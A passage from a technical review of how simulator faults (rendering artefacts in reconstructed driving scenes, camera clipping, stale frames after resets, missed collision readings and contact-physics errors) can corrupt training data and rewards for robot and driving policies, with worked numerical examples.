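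Much of the improvement came from combining training methods. Using only imitation in the last stage gave a collision rate of 22.9%, and using only reinforcement learning gave 14.3%. When Gao and colleagues dropped the extra training term for groups of actions, the rate rose to 24.9%, slightly worse than with imitation alone.

They also removed the penalties one at a time. The table gives the share of test scenes in which each problem occurred.

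| Penalties used in training | Collision | Over 2 m off the route | Over 40° off the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.9% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| No penalty for hitting moving road users | 23.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| No penalty for hitting static obstacles | 14.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| No penalty for leaving the route | 15.1% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| No penalty for wrong heading | 16.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

These results do not clearly test the stopping rule, although each row removes the penalty for one of the events that end a drive. Without the penalty for leaving the route, collisions rose from 8.9% to 15.1%, but Gao and colleagues do not say whether drives in that run still stopped at 2 m. If the drives continued beyond that point, the policy trained on worse images, which could explain some of the rise. The missing penalty could also have caused the rise by itself.

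Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. Heading errors occurred in 1.2% of scenes without the heading penalty and 2.1% with it, but that is only about 4 scenes against 7, and the paper reports only one training run per version. A direct test would keep all four penalties and vary only how long the simulation continues after an event.

### How rendering errors affect a finished planner

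*RECAST* comes closer to isolating the effect of bad images, although it tests driving, not training. Zhao and colleagues used GTRS-Dense, an existing planner that works from camera images, without changing it. They took nine scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, and kept one other vehicle in each. This vehicle cut in front of the planner's car, approached from the opposite direction, or stood still facing it. The nine scenes, three behaviours and two settings for each behaviour gave 54 drives of 16 seconds.

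Zhao and colleagues then changed how the other vehicle looked but kept its programmed movement and collision box the same. Twelve of the 54 drives were free of collisions when the vehicle appeared as Street Gaussians had rebuilt it, compared with 34 when a complete vehicle model replaced it, a difference of 40.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56). The shortest predicted time to collision rose from 0.80 to 2.15 seconds on average.

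*RECAST* builds the complete vehicle by passing a single image from the recording to TRELLIS, a network that generates 3D models from pictures. Lidar points then set the model's size and position. Zhao and colleagues had adapted TRELLIS using pictures of about 12,000 real vehicles, but the original version did almost as well, with 33 collision-free drives. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the vehicle a far side, rather than from the adaptation.

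The experiment shows that rendering errors can change what a planner does, and that a tester could wrongly blame the planner for the resulting crashes. It doesn't show that 34 is closer to the truth than 12, because there are no real drives to compare against. The car covered only about 17% of the remaining route in either case. Zhao and colleagues leave training a policy to future work.

Rendered images can affect planning even without unusual manoeuvres. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, tested UniAD, another driving planner, on real images and on versions of the same scenes from four simulators. The planned path's average error was 0.76 m with real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 m with rendered ones. The 0.82 m result came from their own simulator, which adjusts the lighting of inserted vehicles and aligns them with the road.

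Neither study reports its results by distance from the recorded route. Those figures would help readers judge RAD's 2 m limit, because planning might already get worse at half a metre or might stay reliable far beyond 2 m.

### Repairing what the recording missed

*CARLA-GS* also replaces badly recorded vehicles. The system creates dangerous traffic situations by having a language model pick a vehicle in a recorded scene and plan a risky manoeuvre for it. CARLA computes the vehicle's motion, and the rebuilt scene supplies the images. If a nearby vehicle looks torn in the images, Huang and colleagues replace it with a 3D model that the network SAM-3D builds from frames in which the vehicle was close to the camera. They show the improvement in example pictures but measure only the scene's surfaces and the planned manoeuvres. They do not test a driving policy.

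*ConFixGS* repairs the whole scene. It starts from a network that predicts all the ellipsoids in one pass, which is much faster than fitting them but often leaves objects blurred. The repair then has four steps:

1. The network rebuilds small groups of neighbouring images, which gives sharper views between the recorded ones.
2. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, adds detail to these views.
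3. For each pixel, the program estimates the matching point in the scene, looks that point up in the recorded images, and compares the colours.
4. The program adjusts the ellipsoids for 1,000 rounds, giving less weight to pixels whose colours disagreed.

Before some smoothing, the weight is exp(−e² / (2σ²)), where e is the colour difference and σ sets the tolerance. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, a difference of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.88, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01.

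On Waymo scenes, the repair raised PSNR from 24.6 to 27.9 dB with one starting network and from 20.4 to 24.1 dB with another. Song and colleagues used every fifth image as input and scored the four images between each pair of inputs. The scored viewpoints therefore lie along the recorded route, while a policy in training might veer off to the side. Example pictures from far to the side and from above also look better after the repair, but they can't establish that the new details are correct. These measurements cover only image quality and don't involve a planner or policy.

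### Plausible but false content

Repair models can also add details that the input images don't support. When Song and colleagues gave every generated pixel full weight, the repaired scenes contained walls that looked like cabinets and window patterns that looked like billboards. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, PSNR worsened from 19.0 to 17.5 dB, but FID, which measures how closely a set of images resembles real ones, improved slightly from 166.9 to 161.6 (lower is better). A developer who looked only at FID would have preferred the version with the unsupported details. The weighted version scored better on both measures once a diffusion model had also cleaned up the final images.

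The colour comparison is least useful for points that no recorded image covers. *ConFixGS* usually gives these points a fixed, cautious weight, so invented details can still enter the scene at reduced strength. Song and colleagues also warn that the comparison is less suited to reflections and fast-moving objects, whose true appearance changes between images.

A similar risk arises when a generator fills in the sides of a vehicle that the camera didn't see. A photograph of a car's back doesn't show whether a front door was open, so the generator fills in the front from what cars usually look like. Zhao and colleagues checked generated views of 648 vehicles against real photographs from the same angles, but they had no such photographs for the vehicles in the Waymo scenes.

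In training, a convincing error may do more harm than an obvious one. If a repair model fills an unseen space between two parked vans with open road, the image will be sharp and consistent, and a filter for noisy images will probably not remove it. The policy could then learn to drive into spaces without evidence that they are empty. This risk is plausible but unmeasured. *RECAST*, *CARLA-GS* and *ConFixGS* do not train driving policies, so their results don't show whether the repairs help learning more than the invented details harm it.

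### A parking policy on a real car

Developers can avoid some of these problems by recording more views. For *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned car parks with a handheld camera and lidar, which capture a wider range of viewpoints than sensors fixed to a car. Scanning an underground car park with about 100 spaces takes 10 to 15 minutes. They rebuilt five sites with 3DGS and used the reconstructions to train a parking policy by reinforcement learning, with a conventional path planner guiding the early stages.

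The policy works from rendered camera images, but the value function receives exact overhead maps of the obstacles and parking spaces. A false image therefore can't make the value function overvalue a bad position, as happened in the crash example. Li, Chen and colleagues say they chose this design mainly to make value estimates more stable and reduce computation. They did not compare it with a value function trained on images, so its effect on artefacts is unknown. Collision checks use a height map of the site rather than the ellipsoids.

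Li, Chen and colleagues also trained one policy on images from CARLA and another on images from a conventional surface model built from the same scans. The three policies performed about equally well in simulation but differed on a real car.

| Images used in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real car, 20 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| Surface model from scans | 76.0% | 45% |
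| 3DGS from the same scans | 82.5% | 70% |

The comparison between the two scan-based policies is fairer, but it rests on 14 successes against 9. If both policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The CARLA policy's failure is much clearer, but designers model CARLA's garages by hand, so the garages may have differed from the real car parks in layout as well as appearance.

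In a larger set of 100 real trials, the 3DGS policy succeeded in 65% to 85% of attempts at the four ordinary sites and 55% in a mechanical parking space with about 10 cm of clearance on each side of the car. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute most of the drop from simulation to errors in controlling the real car. A policy trained on 3DGS images can therefore work on real hardware, at least at parking speed and in places scanned for the purpose. RAD's scenes come from ordinary driving clips, which offer far fewer viewpoints, so its policy might not transfer as well.

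## Cameras, lidar and collision sensors in game-engine simulators

A game-engine simulator can draw the far side of a van as clearly as the near side, because a designer has modelled both. Its sensor errors come instead from shortcuts that game engines use to save time. They leave out surfaces that a player should never see, redraw images only at set moments, and use simplified shapes to detect collisions. A player walking down a street rarely notices these shortcuts, but a robot in training repeatedly presses its camera against walls, drives into other vehicles and restarts, and the shortcuts can then produce false data. Isaac Lab and Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator, have similar faults.

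Most of the evidence comes from bug reports, changelogs and documentation. These show that a fault existed and often explain its cause, but they seldom record whether it affected training.

### Walls closer than the near plane

A renderer draws only what lies between a near plane and a far plane, both parallel to the image. If the near plane is 10 cm in front of the camera and a robot stops with its camera 8 cm from a wall, the renderer leaves out the wall and draws the room behind it. A depth camera, which gives a distance for each pixel, might then report 3 m of free space to a robot that is touching the wall.

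The near plane can't sit at zero, because the renderer divides by distance to create perspective. Even a very small setting has a cost. The renderer stores a depth number for each pixel so that near surfaces cover far ones. In the traditional 24-bit format, the smallest difference it can record at distance z is about

z² / (n × 2²⁴),

where n is the distance to the near plane. At 100 m, this is 6 mm if n is 10 cm, but 60 cm if n is 1 mm. Many newer engines use a format that avoids most of this loss.

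In 2018, ducha-aiki, in *[bug] Depth camera sees through walls*, reported that the depth camera in MINOS, a simulator of building interiors, showed what was behind a wall after the simulated robot bumped into it and looked at it diagonally. A maintainer traced this to the near plane, which was at 0.1 for the depth camera but 0.001 for the colour camera. The colour image could therefore show a wall where the depth image showed open space.

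The near plane is flat, which would explain why the viewing angle mattered. Suppose a camera with a 90° field of view directly faces a wall 12 cm away. The whole wall is beyond a near plane at 10 cm. If the camera turns by 45°, one edge of the image points straight at the wall. The wall is still 12 cm away there, but the renderer measures distance along the viewing direction, which gives 12 × cos 45° = 8.5 cm. This is closer than the near plane, so a strip of wall about 15% of the image's width disappears. A robot that hits a wall and turns away passes through this position, and a simulator that lets robots slide along walls can keep it there for many steps.

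The maintainer recommended giving both cameras the same near plane and applying the depth camera's range limits afterwards, in the code that adds sensor noise. Real depth cameras and lidars also have a minimum range, but an object closer than that still blocks the view.

Some versions of Gazebo simulated lidar incorrectly at close range. According to the bug report *Laser scan penetrates objects within minimum range*, a simulated scanner detected the far side of a nearby sphere because Gazebo treated anything inside the minimum range as invisible. If such a scanner has a minimum range of 50 cm and faces a box 30 cm away with a wall behind it at 4 m, it reports 4 m. A real scanner would give no reading or an unreliable one, which a cautious policy could learn to treat as a warning.

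A user of Isaac Sim, the NVIDIA simulator that Isaac Lab is built on, described a similar reading in the forum thread *Issam SIM*. The robot stood on a cube with its camera tilted down, and the camera saw through the cube and returned a depth of about 2 m. A badly placed near plane could cause this, but so could other faults.

None of these reports measured an effect on a trained policy. A policy could plausibly learn to ignore walls at close range or, when searching for an object, to press the robot's camera against walls to see into the next room.

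People have already exploited a comparable fault in Gazebo's logical camera, which lists the objects in its field of view instead of drawing an image. The bug report *[gazebo] Logical camera can see through obstructions* describes the camera detecting objects through a robot arm and through the walls of bins. One commenter, whose team was preparing for a qualifying round, admitted placing the camera horizontally. This unrealistic position gave an advantage until the camera's range was reduced.

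### Surfaces with only one side

Leaving out the front of a wall would do less harm if the camera then saw the inside of its back. Usually it doesn't, because many renderers draw only one side of each surface. A 3D model consists of triangles, and each has an outward direction n. With the camera at c and any point p on the triangle, the renderer draws it only if

n · (c − p) > 0,

which means that the camera is on the outer side. From outside a closed body, the triangles that fail this test are on its far side, where other triangles cover them anyway. Skipping them saves roughly half the work without changing the image.

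When the camera is inside a body, the test removes that body from the image. In the earlier example of a car driving into a queue, suppose the last van's rear doors are at 10 m along the road and its front is at 15 m. The rear doors face backwards, so their outward direction is −1, and the front's is +1. With the camera at 9 m, the test gives −1 × (9 − 10) = 1 for the doors, so the renderer draws them. If the crash leaves the camera at 10.3 m, the test gives −1 × (10.3 − 10) = −0.3 for the doors and 1 × (10.3 − 15) = −4.7 for the front. Both values are negative, so the renderer draws neither surface, and the image shows the road beyond.

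The camera can end up inside the van without a serious physics error. If a designer mounts it slightly outside the car's collision shape, it enters the van before the physics engine detects any contact. Many engines can draw both sides of a surface, so a developer could train one policy with that option on and another with it off, then compare them to measure the effect on learning. For now, that effect is inferred from the arithmetic in the crash example.

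Navigation simulators often use 3D scans of real interiors, and cracks in the mesh, the network of triangles that forms each surface, can also let agents see through walls. Agents trained to find objects such as chairs and towels in scanned buildings sometimes failed after the goal appeared through a crack, which seemed to disturb their behaviour. The agents also received a signal about the goal's presence in the image, so a few pixels visible through a crack could make the goal seem within reach when a wall blocked the way.

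In this case, at least, the researchers observed a link to a trained policy. But they identified these failures by eye and had to distinguish them from several other kinds. Repairing the cracks and repeating the same searches would be a stronger test of the link.

### Rays and simplified shapes

If a collision leaves a simulated lidar inside another body, the distances it returns depend on how the simulator casts rays. A ray caster that tests both sides of each surface returns the distance to the inside of the body's far wall. One that ignores surfaces seen from behind returns the distance to whatever is beyond the body. Some physics engines return zero, because the ray starts in contact with the body.

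Simulated lidar and cameras can also show different shapes for the same object. Contact is faster to compute on simple shapes, so physics engines often replace a detailed model with a box or a convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses the model. If the lidar traces its rays against these collision shapes, it detects a solid block where the camera shows a gap under a table that a small robot could drive through. In simulation, the robot does hit the block. A policy that learns to rely on the lidar over the camera will predict these collisions correctly in the simulator but may avoid usable gaps in a real room.

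CARLA's obstacle detector checks a capsule-shaped region ahead of the vehicle. By default, the region reaches 5 m forward and 0.5 m to each side, according to an older edition of CARLA's *Sensors reference*. A car 1.8 m wide extends 0.9 m to each side, so it can hit a pedestrian who stands entirely outside the region, undetected. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 5 m in about a third of a second. Developers can change both values, so this misleads a policy only if they keep the defaults.

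Some ray casters leave out whole objects. According to Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog*, in December 2025 the developers added a ray caster that can follow moving meshes and kept the earlier one for compatibility. With the earlier one, a moving obstacle may appear in the camera image but not in the scan.

The following month they corrected an angle calculation that had spaced lidar rays differently from what the user requested. Even a small spacing error adds up over a scan. If the code that reads the scan is written for 1° between rays but the true spacing is 1.01°, the hundredth ray is off by 1°, or about 17 cm at a distance of 10 m. The changelog has no information on whether either fault affected training, so any effect is an inference.

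### Scans and images from the wrong moment

A simulated sensor can measure shapes correctly but get their timing wrong. CARLA pauses the physics while it collects a lidar measurement, so all the points in the measurement show the scene at the same instant. By default, the scanner turns ten times a second. If the simulation runs at 20 steps per second, each measurement covers half a turn, and consecutive halves show the scene 50 ms apart. A vehicle approaching at 15 m/s moves 75 cm in that time, so if it lies across the boundary between two halves, its outline has a sudden step. A real scanner spreads the displacement gradually around the turn, except where one turn ends and the next begins.

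Camera images can also arrive late. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 4.2.0 list a fix for a one-frame delay between simulation and rendering, and a special mode with no delay. With frames 20 ms apart, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s would be 1 cm from where the delayed image shows it.

An Isaac Sim user in the thread *Shaking Camera in Isaac SIM* found that every image was one step out of sync with the camera positions, because a new position did not take effect until the simulator ran its next step. The user solved the problem by capturing an image only on every second call.

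A steady camera delay can be useful in training. Real cameras need time to expose and transmit an image, and a policy trained with a similar delay is better prepared for them. A delay that varies with the simulator's workload is harder to justify, because the real robot's delay may not vary that way.

replicator.user.123, in *Camera output lags due to rendering speed*, described this problem while training a reinforcement learning agent in Isaac Sim. After the usual command to advance the simulation, the image did not always match the camera's new position. A different command seemed to wait for the renderer, but the program slowed from 6 to 3 iterations per second as training continued. After about 2,500 steps the image froze, although the camera kept moving, and it remained frozen for more than 10,000 further steps before the user gave up.

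The user reported no results for the agent. But while the camera image was frozen, it contained no information about the current situation, so an agent that relied on it could learn little more from those steps than which actions scored well on average.

Repeated images can also be intentional. Since Isaac Sim 6.0, each sensor by default renders at its own rate instead of on every simulation frame, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Tick Rendering*. If a camera runs at 10 images per second and the policy chooses 50 actions per second, four out of five observations repeat an older image, as they would with a real camera at that rate. But after a reset, the repeated image could come from the previous episode unless the reset forces the camera to redraw.

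### Stale data after a reset

Isaac Lab can return outdated camera images, lidar points and contact readings. It can also return old positions for a robot's links, the rigid segments between its joints, and developers have documented this fault in more detail than the other timing errors.

The cause is how the simulator updates its state. Many physics engines divide a simulation step into two calls, one that calculates where each link is from the joint angles and one that moves the simulation forward in time. PhysX combines both in one call, and its use of the graphics processor makes them difficult to separate. A reset script could therefore set new joint angles but could not update the link positions without also advancing the simulation. The renderer also updated only as part of the simulator's step.

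Suppose a robot arm 1 m long is horizontal when an episode ends, and the reset raises it to vertical. The first observation of the new episode contains the new joint angle but the old hand position, which is 1.4 m from the true one. The camera image also shows the arm still horizontal. No real arm could produce this mismatch between the joint angle and the other two readings.

If the fault affects only the first observation of each episode, 5% of observations are faulty when episodes average 20 steps, and 0.1% when they average 1,000. This fits the developers' remark that the harm depends on how often episodes end.

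The share may understate the harm because the errors in stale images are systematic. The images show the end of the previous attempt, often a crash or a fall, but the rewards that follow come from the new attempt. In the driving example, suppose every crash leads to a reset on clear road, and the first image after the reset still shows the crash. The learner then values crash images at 20, the same as clear road, because the rewards of clear road follow them.

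If the code treats the crash as truncation, it adds this value, discounted, to the crash penalty and gets the same false score of 8. This time the renderer drew the crash correctly but showed it again too late. Treating the crash as termination keeps the false value out of the score. This is only a calculation, and it is unclear from the developers' remark about Isaac Gym whether anything like it happened in practice.

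Automatic resets cause a related problem even if the new images are correct, because the last observation of the old episode never reaches the learning code. PyTorch describes an option in TorchRL, its reinforcement learning library, that replaces the missing observation with NaN ("not a number"). This prevents the first observation of the new episode from being used as the last observation of the old one. But after a truncation, the code still has no final observation from which to estimate the remaining return.

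A policy with memory can carry old data across a reset in its own memory. In November 2025, Isaac Lab's developers fixed a fault that kept this memory from clearing at the end of an episode during evaluation. The fault is evidence of unreliable test results rather than of faulty training.

### Which stale data Isaac Lab can now refresh

The *Known Issues* page still contains an older edition's statement that there is "no direct workaround" for stale data, but later changes have made most of that statement outdated. According to a note on the current page, Isaac Lab 1.2 added a call that updates the link positions after a user sets new joint angles.

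In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*, the reset function recalculates the link positions and redraws the scene as many times as the user has set in `num_rerenders_on_reset` before assembling the observation. This setting replaced an on/off option, which Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env_cfg* describes as off by default because an extra render slows the simulation.

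The developers corrected contact and motion sensors separately in June 2026. These sensors could return old readings when code requested them between a reset and the next physics step. They now return values that the reset fills in, not measurements, so when a robot starts on its feet, its first observation may still show no ground contact.

| Data | What changed | First observation after a reset, by default |
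|---|---|---|
| Link positions | The reset code recalculates them | Up to date |
| Camera images | Users can request extra renders | Out of date |
| Contact and motion sensors | The June 2026 fix blocks old readings | Values filled in by the reset |

*Add parameter to specify number of rerenders after environment reset* (peterd-NV, 2025) proposed a workaround for stale camera images, but users have to turn it on because the setting defaults to 0. A reviewer objected to the extra computation, because each render redraws every simulation, including those that have not reset. The reviewer noted that training may use more than 10,000 simulations, so almost every step includes a reset.

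The arithmetic supports the objection. With 10,000 simulations and episodes of 1,000 steps, about ten simulations reset on each step. If the program normally renders once per step, an extra render on every step that includes a reset nearly doubles the rendering work. With 32 simulations, only about 3% of steps include a reset, so the extra renders add little work.

### Ghosted, blank and skipped frames

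A single extra render may not remove the old image completely. Many renderers combine each new frame with earlier ones to smooth edges and reduce noise. In the simplest form, the displayed image is

Iₜ = a × new frame + (1 − a) × Iₜ₋₁,

where a is the weight of the new frame. After k renders, the old image still contributes (1 − a)ᵏ. If a is 0.1, that is 90% after one render and 35% after ten, and it takes 22 renders to get below 10%. Real renderers try to discard old pixels that no longer fit, so the remains usually fade faster. Any that persist appear as a faint copy, or ghost, of the earlier scene.

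peterd-NV introduced multiple renders for this reason. Isaac Lab can use DLSS, NVIDIA's method for improving rendered images with a neural network, and a single render after a reset left ghosting. Turning DLSS off was not a general solution, because the alternative way of removing noise did not work on computers with ARM64 processors.

Ghosts can also occur during an episode. NVIDIA's *Replicator Troubleshooting*, a guide to the company's tool for generating training images, warns of them in scenes with moving objects or large lighting changes. It advises increasing the number of subframes, the extra rendering passes for each captured image, until the ghosts disappear. Scenes with randomly changing materials need at least two subframes because the new material may otherwise not load in time.

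Neither source includes measurements of how ghosting affects a policy. The trail behind a moving object could act as a cue, since it shows the object's direction of motion in a single image. A policy that has learned to use the simulator's trails may misinterpret the motion blur that real cameras produce.

The same guide recommends turning off anti-aliasing, which smooths jagged edges by blending values across them, if depth images contain unwanted noise. Blending works for colours, but averaging the depths of a cup at 1 m and a wall at 3 m gives 2 m, where there is nothing. Real depth cameras also make errors at edges, so a developer would need to compare the simulated errors with the actual camera's before deciding that the noise is unrealistic.

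The first few images may be blank because the simulator hasn't finished loading surface textures. Isaac Lab's documentation suggests rendering 12 times before using a camera in a standalone script, though the number varies with the scene. The framework's training environments wait for textures by default, but the reset code assembles its observation before the wait begins, so the first image may still be incomplete. A few bad images at the start of a long training run should matter little, whereas stale images recur at every reset. Blank frames would do more damage in a dataset made from thousands of short, separately started recordings.

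Skipped frames can damage a dataset much more. On Windows, Replicator can miss the first frame when it runs from a standalone script, and it can also skip frames scheduled while the simulation is stopped. If a program pairs images with labels by their order, one missing image shifts every later pair. With images 50 ms apart, an object moving at 1 m/s would then be 5 cm from its label in each of those pairs. NVIDIA's guide suggests two warm-up steps for the first problem and a launch option for the second, but it does not include tests on a trained network.

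### Collisions that go unreported

A faulty collision sensor can change the policy's reward even if every image is correct. CVE-2024-33903, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers such a fault in CARLA. According to the description on security company Tenable's website, the collision sensor in versions up to 0.9.15.2 "mishandles some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles", partly because of a missing connection between the sensor's function and the Blueprint library, a collection of component templates.

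The description doesn't specify whether the sensor misses these collisions, reports them late or identifies the wrong object. Missed collisions are a reasonable interpretation, since *ICSFuzz* reports unregistered crashes in CARLA. The description also doesn't cover training, so the effect on a policy is an inference.

The driving example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose the car is behind a cyclist. Waiting for ten steps and then driving on is worth 6.97. If the car hits the cyclist and the sensor registers it, the return is −10. If the sensor misses it and the car drives on unhindered, the return is 20. With a detection rate of q, hitting the cyclist is worth

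−10q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 30q.

Waiting is better only if the sensor detects more than about 43% of these collisions. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers this threshold to about 19%. If the sensor detects none of them, no penalty is large enough to make waiting better.

A missed collision can also add false images to the training data. If the script relies on the collision sensor to end the episode, the drive continues and the camera passes through the pedestrian or bicycle. The policy then receives images from inside a body whose surfaces are drawn on only one side, and is rewarded for making progress.

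Contact sensors on simulated robots can miss touches that fall below a reporting threshold. Until November 2025, Isaac Lab's code for activating contact sensors wrongly set this threshold to 1.0. The developers then lowered it to 0.0 to make detection more sensitive. Under the old setting, a robot hand penalised for touching a table could have brushed it lightly without losing points. The changelog includes no comparison of policies trained before and after the fix.

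Sensors can also report too many events. CARLA's collision sensor may register several collisions in one simulation step. If a reward script deducts 50 points for each report, a car that hits a lamp post, a bush and a wall in one step loses 150 points. The sensor has worked as documented, and the script should count the crash once.

CARLA's lane sensor can raise false alarms because it gets the lane markings from a separate road description file rather than the visible map. Where the two disagree, the sensor can report that the car has crossed a line that does not appear in the image. If the script penalises lane crossings, the policy loses points for crossing a line it cannot see, and it may learn to avoid that stretch of road or to drive farther from its edge than necessary.

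A simulator can also score a success as a failure. In the object searches in scanned buildings, the agent had to stop at one of the goal's viewpoints. Some goal objects had no viewpoints, so an agent that stopped beside one of these objects still failed the episode. The researchers counted these cases among the failures of trained agents and did not measure their effect on learning. If the same gap occurs in training scenes, the missing reward would teach the agent that stopping beside the right object is a mistake.

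## Errors in simulated contact and motion

The simulated motion after a crash can be false even when a collision sensor reports every crash correctly. A physics engine moves bodies in substeps, so two bodies can overlap, and the engine must then separate them. The speed at which it pushes them apart depends on its settings as well as on the collision.

### Hard and soft contact

Many engines, including PhysX, treat contact as hard. Two touching bodies can press on each other or move apart, but not both at once:

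contact force × separating speed = 0.

This rule stops the bodies from sinking further into each other, but it doesn't remove an overlap that already exists. The engine needs an extra correction for that, and the simplest one removes the whole overlap within the next substep. If the overlap is d deep and the substep lasts Δt, the bodies separate at a speed of

v = d / Δt.

If the simulator removes a 10 mm overlap in one 4 ms substep, the objects separate at 0.010 / 0.004 = 2.5 m/s. With a 2 ms substep, the same overlap gives 5 m/s, so the speed depends on a setting with no physical meaning. PhysX threw the can out of the basket at 22 m/s, which corresponds to an overlap of 88 mm with a 4 ms substep. That is wider than a standard drinks can, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the overlap was not real.

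An ordinary collision can't produce such speeds through this correction alone. A body approaching at 1 m/s sinks in by at most 4 mm during a 4 ms substep, so removing the overlap in one substep sends it back at no more than 1 m/s. Higher speeds require a deeper overlap. A reset may have placed two objects in the same spot, a motor may have pressed one body into another for many substeps, or the engine may have miscalculated the depth.

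Engines can limit the damage by removing only part of the overlap in each substep or by capping the speed at which the bodies separate. The *integration parameters* page in the documentation for Rapier, an open-source engine, gives a default cap of 3, which is 3 m/s in a scene measured in metres. At that speed, an overlap of 88 mm takes about seven 4 ms substeps to disappear. Rapier also creates contacts slightly before two bodies touch, so it can stop them at the surface.

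MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robot-learning research, treats contact as soft. It pushes overlapping bodies apart like a damped spring, over a time set by a time constant T, which is 20 ms by default. With the default damping, and ignoring other forces, the overlap d follows

d″ = −(2/T) d′ − d/T²,

where d′ is the rate at which the overlap changes and d″ is its acceleration. If the bodies start at rest with overlap d₀, the separating speed after time t is

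v(t) = d₀ (t/T²) e^(−t/T).

The speed at which the bodies separate peaks at t = T, where it equals d₀ / (2.718 T). After that, the spring would have to pull the bodies back to slow them down, but a contact can only push, so they keep the peak speed. For d₀ = 10 mm and T = 20 ms, that speed is 0.18 m/s, about a fourteenth of the hard-contact result.

A shorter time constant makes the contact stiffer and the exit faster. MuJoCo's documentation advises a time constant of at least two substeps, because a stiffer contact can make the simulation unstable. A safety setting described in MuJoCo's *XML Reference* enforces this minimum by default. With 4 ms substeps, the shortest allowed time constant is 8 ms, and the 10 mm overlap then produces an exit speed of 0.46 m/s.

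Soft contact always leaves some overlap between bodies. At MuJoCo's default settings, a box resting on a floor sinks in by a few tenths of a millimetre. The overlap represents the slight squashing of real materials under load. According to MuJoCo's documentation, letting bodies press together and separate at the same time makes soft contacts more realistic. A small overlap is therefore not evidence of a fault, but a gripper finger 10 mm deep in a steel table is.

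### What the sensors record

Suppose a 0.5 kg mug at rest overlaps a shelf by 10 mm, and a hard-contact engine pushes it out in one 4 ms substep. The mug's velocity reading jumps from 0 to 2.5 m/s. The average force needed for this is

F = m d / Δt² = 0.5 × 0.010 / 0.004² ≈ 310 N,

about 64 times the mug's weight. Halving the substep quadruples the force. A camera that takes 20 images per second then shows the mug moving 12.5 cm from one image to the next.

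These readings agree, so checking the sensors against each other would not reveal the fault. Some engines instead move the bodies apart and discard the extra speed. The camera and the position reading then show a 10 mm jump while the velocity reading stays at zero.

The force spike may also be missing from the policy's observations. If the policy acts once every 50 ms, it receives one observation for about every 12 substeps, and a sensor that reports only the last substep will usually miss the spike. The mug's false velocity lasts longer, so it is more likely to reach the policy.

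### Policies that learned to use overlap

A policy can also benefit from overlap between bodies if the engine corrects it too weakly. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared policies trained in Bullet, an open-source physics engine, with policies trained in a new simulator, which adds an energy term that grows without limit as the gap between two surfaces closes. The new simulator also checks the path of each movement, not just the end point, so bodies can't pass through each other between steps.

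The task was to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm. The policy received the cylinder's position and chose the gripper's velocity. It earned points for moving the cylinder down inside the container and a bonus of 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, with a larger bonus for finishing sooner. The reward included no penalty for overlap.

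After about 20 rounds of training, the policy trained in Midas succeeded in over 90% of tests and the one trained in Bullet in about 75%, each in its own simulator. Chen and colleagues then trained for 30 rounds, ran 200 tests and plotted the cylinder's final positions. The cylinder could fit without overlapping the container only if their centres were within 5 mm of each other. All the successful insertions in Midas met this condition, but 95% of those in Bullet did not. The Bullet policy had learned to finish with the cylinder partly inside the container's wall, which is physically impossible.

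Chen and colleagues then widened the cylinder to 39 mm, which left a gap of 1 mm. After 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded in 85 of 100 tests and the Bullet policy in 2. This result may reflect the opposite error. PyBullet, the version they used, keeps a 1 mm margin around objects, and they could not adjust that margin. In another PyBullet test, a 9 mm beam would not go into a 10 mm notch, although it should fit. The margin may also have closed the 1 mm gap in the cylinder test, so that almost no policy could have succeeded in Bullet.

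The comparison is good evidence that training can settle on impossible positions when the engine allows them. It involved one task and a 2022 version of the engine, and Chen and colleagues did not test either policy on a real robot or in the other simulator.

### When the numbers stop making sense

An overly stiff contact can do worse than throw an object. Suppose strong damping should slow a body down, but the substep is so long that the correction is three times the body's velocity. The new velocity is

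v − 3v = −2v.

The body now moves twice as fast in the opposite direction, and the next substep doubles its speed again. If it starts at 1 m/s, then after 128 substeps, or about half a second at 4 ms each, its speed exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store, and the computer records it as infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives an undefined result, NaN (not a number). Almost any calculation that uses NaN also gives NaN, so the failure spreads to every body and sensor reading that depends on the affected values.

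Simple checks also stop working when a value is NaN. A script might end an episode when a robot's height falls below 0.3 m. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so a robot with an undefined height never counts as fallen.

mihai.anca13 described a failure of this kind on NVIDIA's developer forum. In a simulation of a robot arm, a table and a mug, the mug's position, orientation and velocity turned to NaN after a seemingly random number of steps and stayed that way until the user's own reset function ran. In one case, the arm had not touched the mug. Replaying the same actions did not reproduce the fault.

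Replies suggested first that the simulation had become unstable, and later that objects might have started out overlapping. The user tested the second idea by placing objects inside each other, and they flew apart without producing a NaN. The thread does not settle the cause, but it shows that deep overlap and numerical failure are separate problems, and that the simulator could return undefined numbers without resetting.

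### Silent resets

According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the engine checks positions, velocities and accelerations during every step and automatically resets the simulation if any value is invalid or too large. The reset returns the joints to the model's default positions and sets velocities, controls and the clock to zero. This state may differ from the starting state the training script would have chosen.

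The engine prints a warning the first time each type of problem occurs and counts later ones. But the counters return to zero at every reset, so a count read at the end of a training run covers only the time since the last reset. Because the reset happens inside the physics engine, the learning code treats the new state as the result of the last action unless the training script checks the warnings or detects that the clock has gone backwards.

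Suppose a legged robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that standing is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot is toppling, and the episode would normally end on the next step, which makes its present state worth about 1. The simulation then fails, and the engine puts the robot back in a standing pose. The learner records a transition from toppling to standing, and bootstrapping gives

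1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

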